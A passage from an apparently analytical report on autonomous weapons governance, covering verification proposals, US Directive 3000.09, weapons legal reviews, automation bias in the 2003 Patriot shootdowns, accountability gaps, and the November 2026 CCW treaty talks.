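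The audit cannot detect attacks that were never recorded. If an army made 1,000 recorded attacks, all on a person's command, and another 200 with unregistered autonomous drones, the treaty body could examine all 1,000 records and find nothing wrong. A state that intended to cheat would presumably do it this way. Gubrud believes that the scheme, together with inspections of bases and factories and each state's own intelligence, would deter any state from cheating. For unregistered weapons, deterrence would depend almost entirely on the inspections and intelligence.

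The treaty body could also start from attacks that outsiders know about. Altmann suggests collecting witness reports and searching the internet for signs of violations. If a tenth of a state's drone strikes had no record, investigators who asked for the records of 30 strikes found this way would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9³⁰). That assumes the 30 are a random sample, which strikes with surviving witnesses are not. The state could also reply that the drone belonged to someone else, or that an artillery shell did the damage.

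### Evidence that the owner does not control

In March 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology. Kallenborn uses the case to introduce the problem of telling, without the owner's help, whether a weapon acted alone.

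Some of his clues come from watching the fighting. Drones that respond faster than any person could are probably autonomous. So are hundreds of drones that adapt to events together, since an army is unlikely to have enough operators to steer them all. Drones following preset routes can look similar, so investigators would have to see how the group reacts to something unexpected.

Other evidence comes from wreckage. If a captured drone has no means of receiving commands, that is strong evidence that it was autonomous. Kallenborn also thinks the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that it was not. Mittelsteadt is more cautious, because an ordinary processor may be enough to run AI on a small drone. The presence of an AI chip does not prove that a drone was autonomous either, since a remotely operated drone may use one for guidance. Investigators could learn more from flight logs and stored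 video, but armies can encrypt them or build the drone to destroy itself. The attacker's enemy also often recovers the wreckage and has a motive to tamper with it.

Such clues will seldom prove a violation, but the treaty body can use them to decide which records to request. Altmann lists similar signs as grounds for a challenge, including a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could handle. An innocent state would then benefit from its glass boxes, because it could answer a false accusation with a record whose hash the treaty body already held before the dispute began.

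### Chips that would enforce the agreement

A more ambitious idea is to enforce the treaty through hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a second processor, sealed in with an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders how the chip has been used and block anything that broke an agreed rule. They intend these devices, called flexHEGs, mainly for data centres, but suggest that states could use them to show each other that their drones need a person in the loop.

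If the device only reports, a state can stop the reports whenever it likes, though its rivals will notice. If the device enforces the rule, the state stays bound even after it changes its mind. The chip in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture would also enforce rules, but the state that owns the weapon would write them, whereas the states in an agreement would set a flexHEG's rules together.

Each of those states would worry that another had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and that the device would lock if their results differed. In their illustration, this might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. An occasional false lock would be tolerable in a data centre, but on a drone in combat it would disable the weapon.

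Inspectors would also pick finished devices at random and test them thoroughly. If they tested one device in 1,000 and an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one compromised device (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

Aarne and Petrie call the military use of these devices "still quite speculative". Nobody yet knows how to turn an arms control commitment into a rule that a chip can check, or how other states could inspect the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon. They also ask how to stop an army from swapping the device for an unrestricted chip when war breaks out. This last problem looks hardest for small drones, whose processors are cheap parts that a technician can replace. A glass box cannot prevent an attack, but an army risks less by fitting one, because the weapon can still fire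 if the recorder fails.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

States have accepted intrusive checks on their most secret weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they declare their nuclear sites and materials or, in other treaties, their missiles and bombers. Inspectors check the declarations using seals, cameras, serial numbers, random samples and short-notice visits. Some agreements also allow challenge inspections at almost any location in the country.

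Baker looked at three groups of treaties and found no known major failure in the strongest system in each. An earlier system of inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments strengthened the inspections after Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite them.

The glass boxes resemble that weaker system because they check only what a state has registered. To find the rest, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites. A detailed register would still help them, because detailed lies are easier to detect. Baker cites Syria, which claimed to have bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, although the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

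The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, and making them usable in weapons is the hardest step in building a bomb. Radiation detectors can't find the software that makes a drone autonomous, and Kallenborn notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Baker's optimism about AI concerns the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than drones.

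Nuclear inspection also grew in stages, with each of the strongest systems following a weaker one. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system that states can extend. Altmann similarly suggests that, before any treaty, states could voluntarily give their hashes to a trusted intermediary. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies much the same principle to nuclear weapons, proposing a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to check warheads without revealing their secrets.

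The recent record on verification is less encouraging. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States created 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight.

### Whether a ban is "technically unverifiable"

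The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence opposed a ban in 2021, partly because it thought nobody could verify one. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* concluded that states had "no feasible technical manner" of showing each other whether a weapon was autonomous. Like Ford, the commission doubted that states would let inspectors see the code.

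Altmann agrees with NSCAI about inspecting weapons, but replies that checks after an attack can establish compliance "with an adequate degree of certainty". Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because in the same chapter NSCAI recommended research into weapons that produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a violation. Gubrud and Altmann had published a design for such records eight years earlier.

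How reliable verification must be depends on the treaty's purpose. Mittelsteadt quotes Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defense secretary, who wanted verification to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Glass boxes alone do not meet that standard. They are best at exposing autonomous attacks by registered weapons, months after the event, while generals most fear a surprise attack by a secret fleet. Gubrud and Altmann accept that strategic threats may need stronger measures. Their scheme better suits a humanitarian rule about how armies fight, because evidence that arrives a year late can still lead to a prosecution or a change in practice.

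No one appears to have published a prototype or field test of the glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann called their 2013 design a "conceptual sketch", and in 2024 Altmann still listed development and testing as remaining work. He suggests starting with simulations, then running hardware trials with willing governments, as Britain and Norway did for verifying nuclear disarmament. Until someone runs such trials, nobody can say what share of staged attacks an auditor would recognise, and the audit calculations depend on that share.

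Better evidence might not persuade governments. Altmann writes that some governments have used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. When the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, verification was a major point of contention. The government then asked the National Academies to study the technical questions, and they reported in 2002 and 2012. The United States has still not ratified the treaty.

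## National rules, human approval and responsibility

A government can restrict its own autonomous weapons without a treaty or inspectors, though it can also loosen the rules whenever it likes. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, is probably the most detailed public example. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive sets out how the armed forces must design, test and approve autonomous weapons but, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported, does not prohibit any particular weapon.

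### Directive 3000.09, clause by clause

The best-known clause requires a weapon's design to leave the people who command and operate it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not require a person to approve each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, pointed out that the 2012 version never used the phrase "human in the loop", and the 2023 version doesn't use it either. A commander who studies an area, chooses a weapon and limits its search to an hour has exercised judgement, even if nobody watches the attack.

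American diplomats told CCW members in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Many other states prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group later said this requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, timely judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability. This standard is stricter because it concerns what the user actually knows and can do, while the directive concerns what the design allows. Engineers cannot determine from either phrase how much information or time is enough.

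The directive is more specific about testing. The armed forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and test it again after changes to check that its critical safety features still work. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure. Someone has to set one before tests can show whether a weapon meets it, because the number of trials needed depends on the figure chosen.

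Weapons must also be protected against tampering by "unauthorized parties", in proportion to the harm it could cause. The Pentagon's own engineers are authorised, and the directive requires that they be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. This is sensible for correcting faults, but the same access would let them remove a limit.

A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. If an enemy has jammed the link to the operator, the weapon can only end the attack. This rule works for a drone that detects it has drifted off course, but not for one that misidentifies a bus as an army lorry within the intended time and area.

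The last safeguard is a review by senior officials. Three must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces put it into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The officials check that the design meets the other clauses and that lawyers have reviewed it. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

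The directive exempts many weapons from this review. Supervised weapons don't need it if they defend bases, ships, vehicles or deployed drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles, and neither do weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, although a separate clause on legal review still applies.

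Outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is. In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon introduced the review, a spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed it, according to DefenseScoop (2023). After the 2023 revision, an official said the process had started but he could not say much about it because it was classified. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

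### The directive's status in late 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November, so the 2023 directive is apparently still in force.

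The memorandum suggests what the update may contain. It calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, but also for faster adoption and fewer barriers to deployment. It also says no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon applies this to weapons, suppliers could not keep the power to disable them, which was one of the few ways to restrain an owner.

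A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would offset the risks of a rapid revision if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Pentagon could then no longer delete the phrase by itself, though it would still decide in practice what is appropriate. Congress had not finished the bill by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

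Analysts also disagree about what the directive should cover. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone that delivers the explosive, although the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones may make the decision that matters. It argues that the definition should cover both. The present directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a targeting program could avoid the senior review if officials classed it as ordinary software. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also calls for updating the definitions.

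The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The doctrine describes systems in which a human initiates actions as current practice, and envisions others in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. If so, the military has chosen this practice, because Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

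### Legal reviews that a state carries out on itself

More than 170 states have a treaty duty to check new weapons before they use them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

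Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the results. In the United States, military lawyers do most of this work, and the Pentagon's general counsel helps with weapons that need senior approval. Sweden uses a standing group that includes lawyers and military, medical and technical experts. In Britain, military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews, which the ministry keeps confidential. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a formal review procedure.

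Lawyers reviewing a rifle ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. They can leave judgments about distinction and proportionality in each attack to the soldier who fires it. An autonomous weapon carries out part of the attack itself, so the lawyers also need to know how often it misidentifies targets, and in what surroundings. They depend on engineers for that evidence and may be unable to repeat the tests. They can respond by limiting approval to certain conditions, such as use at sea.

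The bigger difficulty is that software changes after approval. Suppose engineers update a recognition program 20 times, and each update changes its answer for a random 1 per cent of scenes. No single update looks important, but together they change the answer at least once for about 18 per cent of scenes (1 − 0.99²⁰). The program in use then behaves differently from the one the lawyers approved. If the weapon keeps learning while in use, the lawyers have no fixed version to approve.

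A ministry can freeze a weapon's software between legal reviews. Lawyers can also approve limits within which engineers may change the software, as long as each version passes the same tests. These measures delay updates, which can be dangerous if an update corrects an error that is killing people. Armies at war also want to retrain their software whenever the enemy changes its camouflage.

Hegseth has pushed for quick legal reviews. A memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026 said that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He later issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be plenty for a gun that shoots down drones over a desert base. But if a weapon's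 software were updated weekly, a 10-day review of one version would still be under way when the next arrived.

Britain relies less on a fixed procedure than the United States does. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so in practice the standard is close to the American one. The main difference is that Britain has no official definition of an autonomous weapon. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt one, but the government declined. British officials therefore have to decide whether human involvement is appropriate without a definition of which weapons the question applies to, whereas American officials can look up whether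 a weapon needs three signatures.

### What happened with Patriot in 2003

Both countries could satisfy their rules by having a person either approve each attack or supervise the weapon and stop it if something goes wrong. The Patriot air defence system, which American forces used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, failed under both arrangements.

On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, and the battery had limited contact with its headquarters. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They believed a missile was heading for them and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for that type of missile were too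 broad, and that the crew's training had emphasised quick reactions.

On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre writes that the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

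The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board saw a reason for this, since people could not keep up with a heavy missile attack, but the Iraq war did not involve one. The coalition made about 41,000 flights, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, or one for roughly every 4,500 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate will produce some false alarms.

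John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He doubted that more training would be enough, because people are bad at watching a machine for weeks while nothing happens and then judging it correctly within seconds.

People who can reject a machine's wrong answers may also reject correct ones, as other crews have done. When the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was diving towards them.

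### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked 80 students to watch for events on a set of gauges during a simulated flight task. Half also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The researchers said that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

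Students who relied on the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without a computer missed only 3 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges in front of them showed the correct information.

These were students with little at stake, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a related 1998 study of airline pilots, every pilot who received a false warning of an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire. Many of them later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

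Michael Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to war in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then saw advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers.

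People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it too much, and the effect levelled off among people with the most knowledge and experience. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also mattered. If an army gives its operators only a short course on a new system, it might therefore take them from too much distrust to too much trust. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not trained crews whose mistakes could kill someone, so the study can't show how large the effect would be in combat.

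How a force organises the work also matters. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the US Army's Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships. They found that, although both systems can fire automatically, the Navy's doctrine and training kept people more firmly in charge, while the Army relied on automation by default. Both approaches would satisfy a rule that requires only human supervision.

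A ministry could test whether its operators check the advice they receive. Airport security staff sometimes see a false image of a weapon in a passenger's bag, which tests whether they are paying attention. An army could insert wrong targets into an operator's list and block any attack on them. If operators approve 13 out of 20 wrong targets, their approval is a weak safeguard. The army could also ask operators to judge the sensor images before they see the software's answer, so that they can compare it with their own opinion.

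### One minute for each target

Software can propose targets faster than people can check them. If it proposes 60 an hour to one operator, the operator has one minute per target to look at the images, find out how old the information is, consider who else is nearby and decide whether the expected harm is excessive.

Even an operator who needs an average of only 50 seconds to check each target will fall behind, because targets arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Under the usual assumptions for a queue with random arrivals and varying checking times, a target would wait about four minutes on average before the operator looked at it. As the list grows and a commander asks why it is late, the operator can easily shorten it by checking targets less carefully.

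A careful check of one target might take five minutes. Checking sixty targets an hour would then occupy five operators without a break, so a sensible commander would assign six or seven. An army can assign that many, but it may have bought the software to save staff.

| Time to check one target | Targets one operator can check in an hour | Operators needed for 60 an hour, without breaks |
|---|---|---|
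| 20 seconds | 180 | 1 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 12 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 30 |

If one in ten of the 60 proposals were wrong, and a hurried operator accepted wrong advice as often as the students did, about four wrong attacks an hour would go ahead (60 × 0.1 × 0.65). A person would have approved each one. The students' rate is only an illustration, since nobody has published a comparable figure for soldiers choosing real targets.

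The best-known report of very short approval times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine about an Israeli program called Lavender. According to six unnamed intelligence officers, it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and served only as a "stamp of approval". Sources said the main check was whether the target was a man, although the army knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

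The Israeli military denied this, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and military orders. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement without records of how long the analysts spent and what they looked at. The officers' account is at least arithmetically possible, since one person spending 20 seconds on each name could approve 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days.

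By both sides' accounts, people ordered the attacks, so Lavender is decision-support software and not an autonomous weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that required only a human command would therefore not affect it. An effective rule on human approval would need to set a minimum amount of information and a maximum workload for the people approving attacks. Commanders would resist these limits most strongly when they had many targets.

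### Whether anyone is responsible

If an autonomous weapon attacks a bus by mistake, it may be unclear whom to blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow uses this problem to argue against such weapons. He starts from the principle that a war may be fought only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, then considers who that could be.

The designers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong target, in which case the army accepted the risk. If the weapon also learns from experience, the designers no longer determine what it does. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the weapon out but did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for adults to control fully but is not mature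 enough to bear the blame.

He was writing about machines far more independent than a Harpy. A commander can foresee most of what might happen with a weapon that has a fixed program, a narrow target profile and an hour of fuel. The argument becomes stronger as weapons learn more and operate for longer.

The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to release a weapon that might make mistakes in that place at that time. An officer who fires artillery into a town without finding out who is there can't defend himself by saying that he did not choose which house the shells hit. Directive 3000.09 adopts this view by requiring everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. States are answerable too, because Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed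 forces do and requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it.

This reply deals with careless commanders, but it leaves a gap in criminal responsibility when everyone has been careful. Suppose testers found one error in 1,000 attacks, lawyers approved the weapon, the commander chose a quiet area, and the weapon still hit a bus. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, or in some courts recklessness, and none of these people had any of those states of mind. The same gap already exists when an ordinary missile goes off course because a fin breaks. Autonomous weapons could make it larger, because more deaths would result from an error rate that people had accepted in advance.

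In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes narrowing the responsibility gap by making states pay for serious harm caused by their autonomous weapons, without anyone having to prove that a person was at fault. The law in many countries treats the owners of dangerous animals or explosives in a similar way. No one would go to prison for an honest mistake, but victims would receive compensation, and states would have a financial reason to buy better safeguards. The proposal would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to bear moral responsibility.

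### Naming a responsible officer and holding one to account

A legal control can be much easier to achieve than a technical one, in the sense that a ministry can decide quickly who is responsible. Britain's 2024 rules on military AI, for example, require each part of the defence ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. A minister can sign an order like this in a day, but an engineer may need years to build software that recognises surrendering soldiers.

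Ensuring that people follow the order is harder. The Pentagon adopted six principles for responsible AI in 2021. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once in use.

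The Pentagon office that helps people apply the principles had permission in 2023 to hire ten staff, but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The ten projects are a small selection from more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, the Pentagon had chosen these principles itself, and no foreign government or treaty prevented it from applying them.

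Rules on responsibility can also push officials towards approval. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum requires a responsible owner and a deadline for every approval hurdle, and a signed explanation from anyone who rejects a request. An official who delays a weapon must therefore answer for the delay within weeks. If an approved weapon later kills civilians, an investigation may take years and may not reach the person who approved it. Delay can also lead to deaths, because a base without a working defence is exposed to enemy drones.

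Enforcement is hardest when a ministry has to act against its own forces. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. People chose the target and fired, so no one could attribute the attack to an algorithm. The US military investigated itself and blamed human errors and equipment failures. It disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges because, it said, they had not known the building was a hospital. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry but never got one.

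Holding a state responsible can take just as long. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice in 1989 over the airliner that the Vincennes had shot down. The two governments settled in 1996, nearly eight years after the attack. The United States, which had by then given the ship's captain a medal for his service in command, agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

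## Treaties between states

Iran based its case over the airliner partly on civil aviation treaties that both countries had joined. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States that want one have sought it under the CCW since 2013, and failed again in November 2026 after a night of arguing over the word "negotiate".

### How the CCW makes a rule

The CCW is a framework for separate agreements, called protocols, on particular weapons. It has five, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. New rules on autonomous weapons would normally become a sixth, in four steps:

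1. The CCW's 128 parties give a group of governmental experts a mandate, which sets its task and its meeting days. They do this at a yearly meeting or at the larger review conference held every five years.
2. The experts, mostly diplomats, lawyers and officers sent by their governments, work on a text and report back.
3. The parties decide whether to negotiate a protocol. If they do, they later adopt the finished text.
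4. Each government decides whether to accept the protocol, often after its parliament has approved it (ratification). The protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it, and binds only those that have.

The first three steps need consensus, which means that no party objects. The parties apply this rule even to the group of experts, whose 2022 mandate required it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus" (United Nations, 2022). One state can therefore block a protocol at several points before ratification.

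According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties first asked in 2013 for an informal meeting of experts. Three meetings followed, and the 2016 review conference set up the formal group. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature. The United Nations (2025) restated this mandate. An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct, so states with opposite aims could all accept the task.

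### What the experts agreed and what they cut

The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, summarised them the following week at the United Nations preparatory meeting for the review conference. The elements include a working definition of the weapons, a statement that international humanitarian law applies, and a requirement for "control and human judgement" in their use. They also cover ways to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and responsibility for its use.

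The final text left out much of the technical content of earlier drafts. Brazil said that all the earlier drafts had mentioned the weapons' reliability and predictability and the traceability of their use, but that the final text did not. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted the absence of legal reviews of modified weapons. A treaty based only on the agreed elements would therefore give inspectors little basis for demanding a recorder like Altmann's. It would also leave open whether lawyers must review a weapon again after a software update.

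Austria's delegation blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations it did not name. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. The American delegation said the group had simply needed more time for some topics, including when to review modified weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the result "significantly watered down", though it thought the text left room for more in November.

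Some governments also interpreted the remaining wording narrowly. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegation told the United Nations session that "must" only restates states' existing duties. It added that the terms "control" and "human judgement" set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

### From 163 votes to one verb

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. In October, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews. The General Assembly's resolution the previous year had asked CCW parties only to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

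Such resolutions are recommendations. This one's total of 163 states is also a limited guide to views within the CCW, because the convention has 128 parties and at least 35 of those states are outside it. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

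The review conference opened in disarray on 16 November because Russia blocked the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a treaty supporter's account, describes the week's negotiations over the wording. A clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the main words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what the term meant.

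During the night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock the draft on screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3.30 both terms had been removed.

The parties told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that a binding instrument is still possible. The experts could draft a complete treaty under this mandate, but a single state could then insist on calling it a declaration.

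### What each government asked for

Accounts of the November talks disagree about who was responsible, and much of the bargaining was private. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that diplomats accused Russia of stalling while the American delegation looked for wording everyone could accept. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. The table compares these reports with what the governments said in September.

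| State | Its own statement in September | Reports about November |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions; states should choose their own forms of human control; the group should remain a forum for discussion | Refused "negotiate" (Løvold) |
| United States | Work for several more years, with more sessions and technical subgroups, on how existing law applies | Weakened the text (Løvold); sought consensus wording (RBC-Ukraine) |
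| China | Supports developing rules, under a mandate acceptable to all | Supported a new protocol or was ready to (RBC-Ukraine) |
| India | More time to deliberate; no stigma on new technology | |
| Israel | Ready to continue discussions; the elements do not settle an instrument's nature | Opposed the push for binding rules (Khaama Press) |
| Türkiye | The work should not lead to a binding instrument | Preferred a non-binding agreement (RBC-Ukraine) |
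| France | The next mandate could be for negotiations, but France would accept another that commands consensus | Preferred a non-binding agreement (RBC-Ukraine) |
| Brazil | Negotiate a binding protocol; merely continuing to deliberate is unacceptable | Proposed a binding treaty with six other states (Khaama Press) |

Russia's position is the clearest, since the reports match its own statement. The American statement is compatible with both accounts of what happened in November, because delegations seeking a compromise could see a request for several more years of work on existing law as helpful, while those who want a treaty soon could see it as obstructive. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch criticised an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine. The United States had also stayed away in June from the first UN meeting on military AI in general, described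 in Klare (2026).

RBC-Ukraine's article leaves France's position unclear, which is why the government's own statements matter. The article lists France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also says that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were ready to. Both can be true if France would accept a treaty but did not want to push for one.

By September, the Red Cross delegate was tired of deliberation. The delegate repeatedly told the preparatory meeting that the experts' task was finished, and concluded that their mandate had ended.

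### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most treaty supporters want states to prohibit the most dangerous autonomous weapons and limit how militaries use the others, because a ban on all of them would include the guns that protect warships from missiles.

The ICRC (2026) proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that are designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and tanks, and not a bus or bridge that becomes a target through its use. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol with both sets of rules.

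A munition that targets radars over open sea might pass these tests, while a drone that searches a town for men with rifles would not. The difference is what the sensors look for. A weapon that targets tanks could remain legal even though it kills their crews, because its target profile describes a vehicle. This distinction suits the technology, though some people will find it odd. Software recognises tanks more reliably than combatants, and civilians are far less likely to be mistaken for tanks than for combatants.

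"Unpredictable" is harder to apply. Every weapon sometimes misses, so states would need to specify how much uncertainty is too much, and in which surroundings. They could do this with test results and agreed limits, so it matters that reliability and predictability were dropped from the experts' text.

### Whether existing law is enough

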